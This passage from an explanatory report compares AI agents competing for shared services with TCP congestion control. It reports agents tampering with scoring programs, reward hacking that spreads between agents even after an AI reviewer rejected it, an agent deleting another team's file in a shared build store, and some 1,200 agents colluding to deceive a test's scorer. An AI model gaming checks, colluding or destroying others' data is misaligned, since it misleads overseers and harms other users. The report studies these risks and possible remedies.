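Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Few of the described cases involve shared resources. In one such case, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A model could score well on this test and still send a struggling website a thousand requests a minute, because doing so completes the task without cheating.

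The tracker does show that some kind of restraint varies widely between models and that developers can change it. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and the later Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. At the tracker's rates, if nine tenths of agents ran the model that cheated least and one tenth ran the model that cheated most, that tenth would do about 90% of the cheating.

Bad behaviour may also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested six frontier models on tasks that an agent could pass by fooling an automatic check. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents that share code and messages can copy each other's methods,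 whereas TCP senders cannot, because they never see how a competitor got its bandwidth.

### Proposals for a commons of agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Each calls for a different remedy. Ezaki's agents miscoordinated, and giving them different numbers helped because none of them gained from the crowding. Assistants competing for an API are in conflict, and giving them random numbers does not remove their reason to take more. Collusion would be even harder to contain. According to Faisal, during a security test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

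To address conflicts, Willis and colleagues recommend reputation systems, communication channels and limits on what agents can do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a governance framework shared by all the organisations must enforce the limits.

Other proposals deal with the overload signal. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, would require clients to back off when a server rejects a request without giving a waiting time. Some APIs report how many requests a customer has left, and HiveMind uses this number to pause agents before they reach the limit.

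Clients that share a quota cannot see each other's load. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) presents two algorithms that estimate this load from limited feedback and use the estimate to time retries. In emulations with up to 100 clients, they cut rejections by as much as 97.3% compared with exponential backoff, but jobs took somewhat longer to finish. A user who cares only about speed would therefore have a reason to keep using exponential backoff.

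### How the conditions compare

| Condition | TCP senders | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the default | A few operating system makers, and large companies for their own servers | A few model companies and many developers of agent software, but users can change instructions and agents can write their own clients |
| How clear the overload signal is | Loss usually means congestion, but can have other causes | An error code can state the cause and the waiting time, but some services only become slow |
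| Gain from defecting | More bandwidth at a shared bottleneck, up to the speed of the user's own line | Faster results where a service has no limit per customer, and little gain where it has one |
| Whether defection is visible | Hardly ever to other senders, and only partly to routers | To the service if it can identify the operator, but rarely to other clients |
| Who can enforce | Routers and Internet providers | The service, the network that protects it, and the company that runs the model |

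The gain from defecting depends mostly on how the service allocates its capacity. Suppose ten operators each send 20 requests per second to a service that can answer 100 and picks among them at random. Each operator gets 10 answers per second. If one raises its rate to 200, it gets about 53, and the others drop to about 5 each. If the service instead caps each operator at 10 answers per second, the operator gains nothing by sending more requests.

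TCP has no counterpart to the company that runs an agent's model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the rate limits that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI place on their customers. An agent that consults its model before every step cannot act faster than these limits allow. But these limits protect the model company's own servers, and a single reply can contain a script that sends thousands of requests to someone else's servers. Users who run a downloaded model on their own machines avoid the limits.
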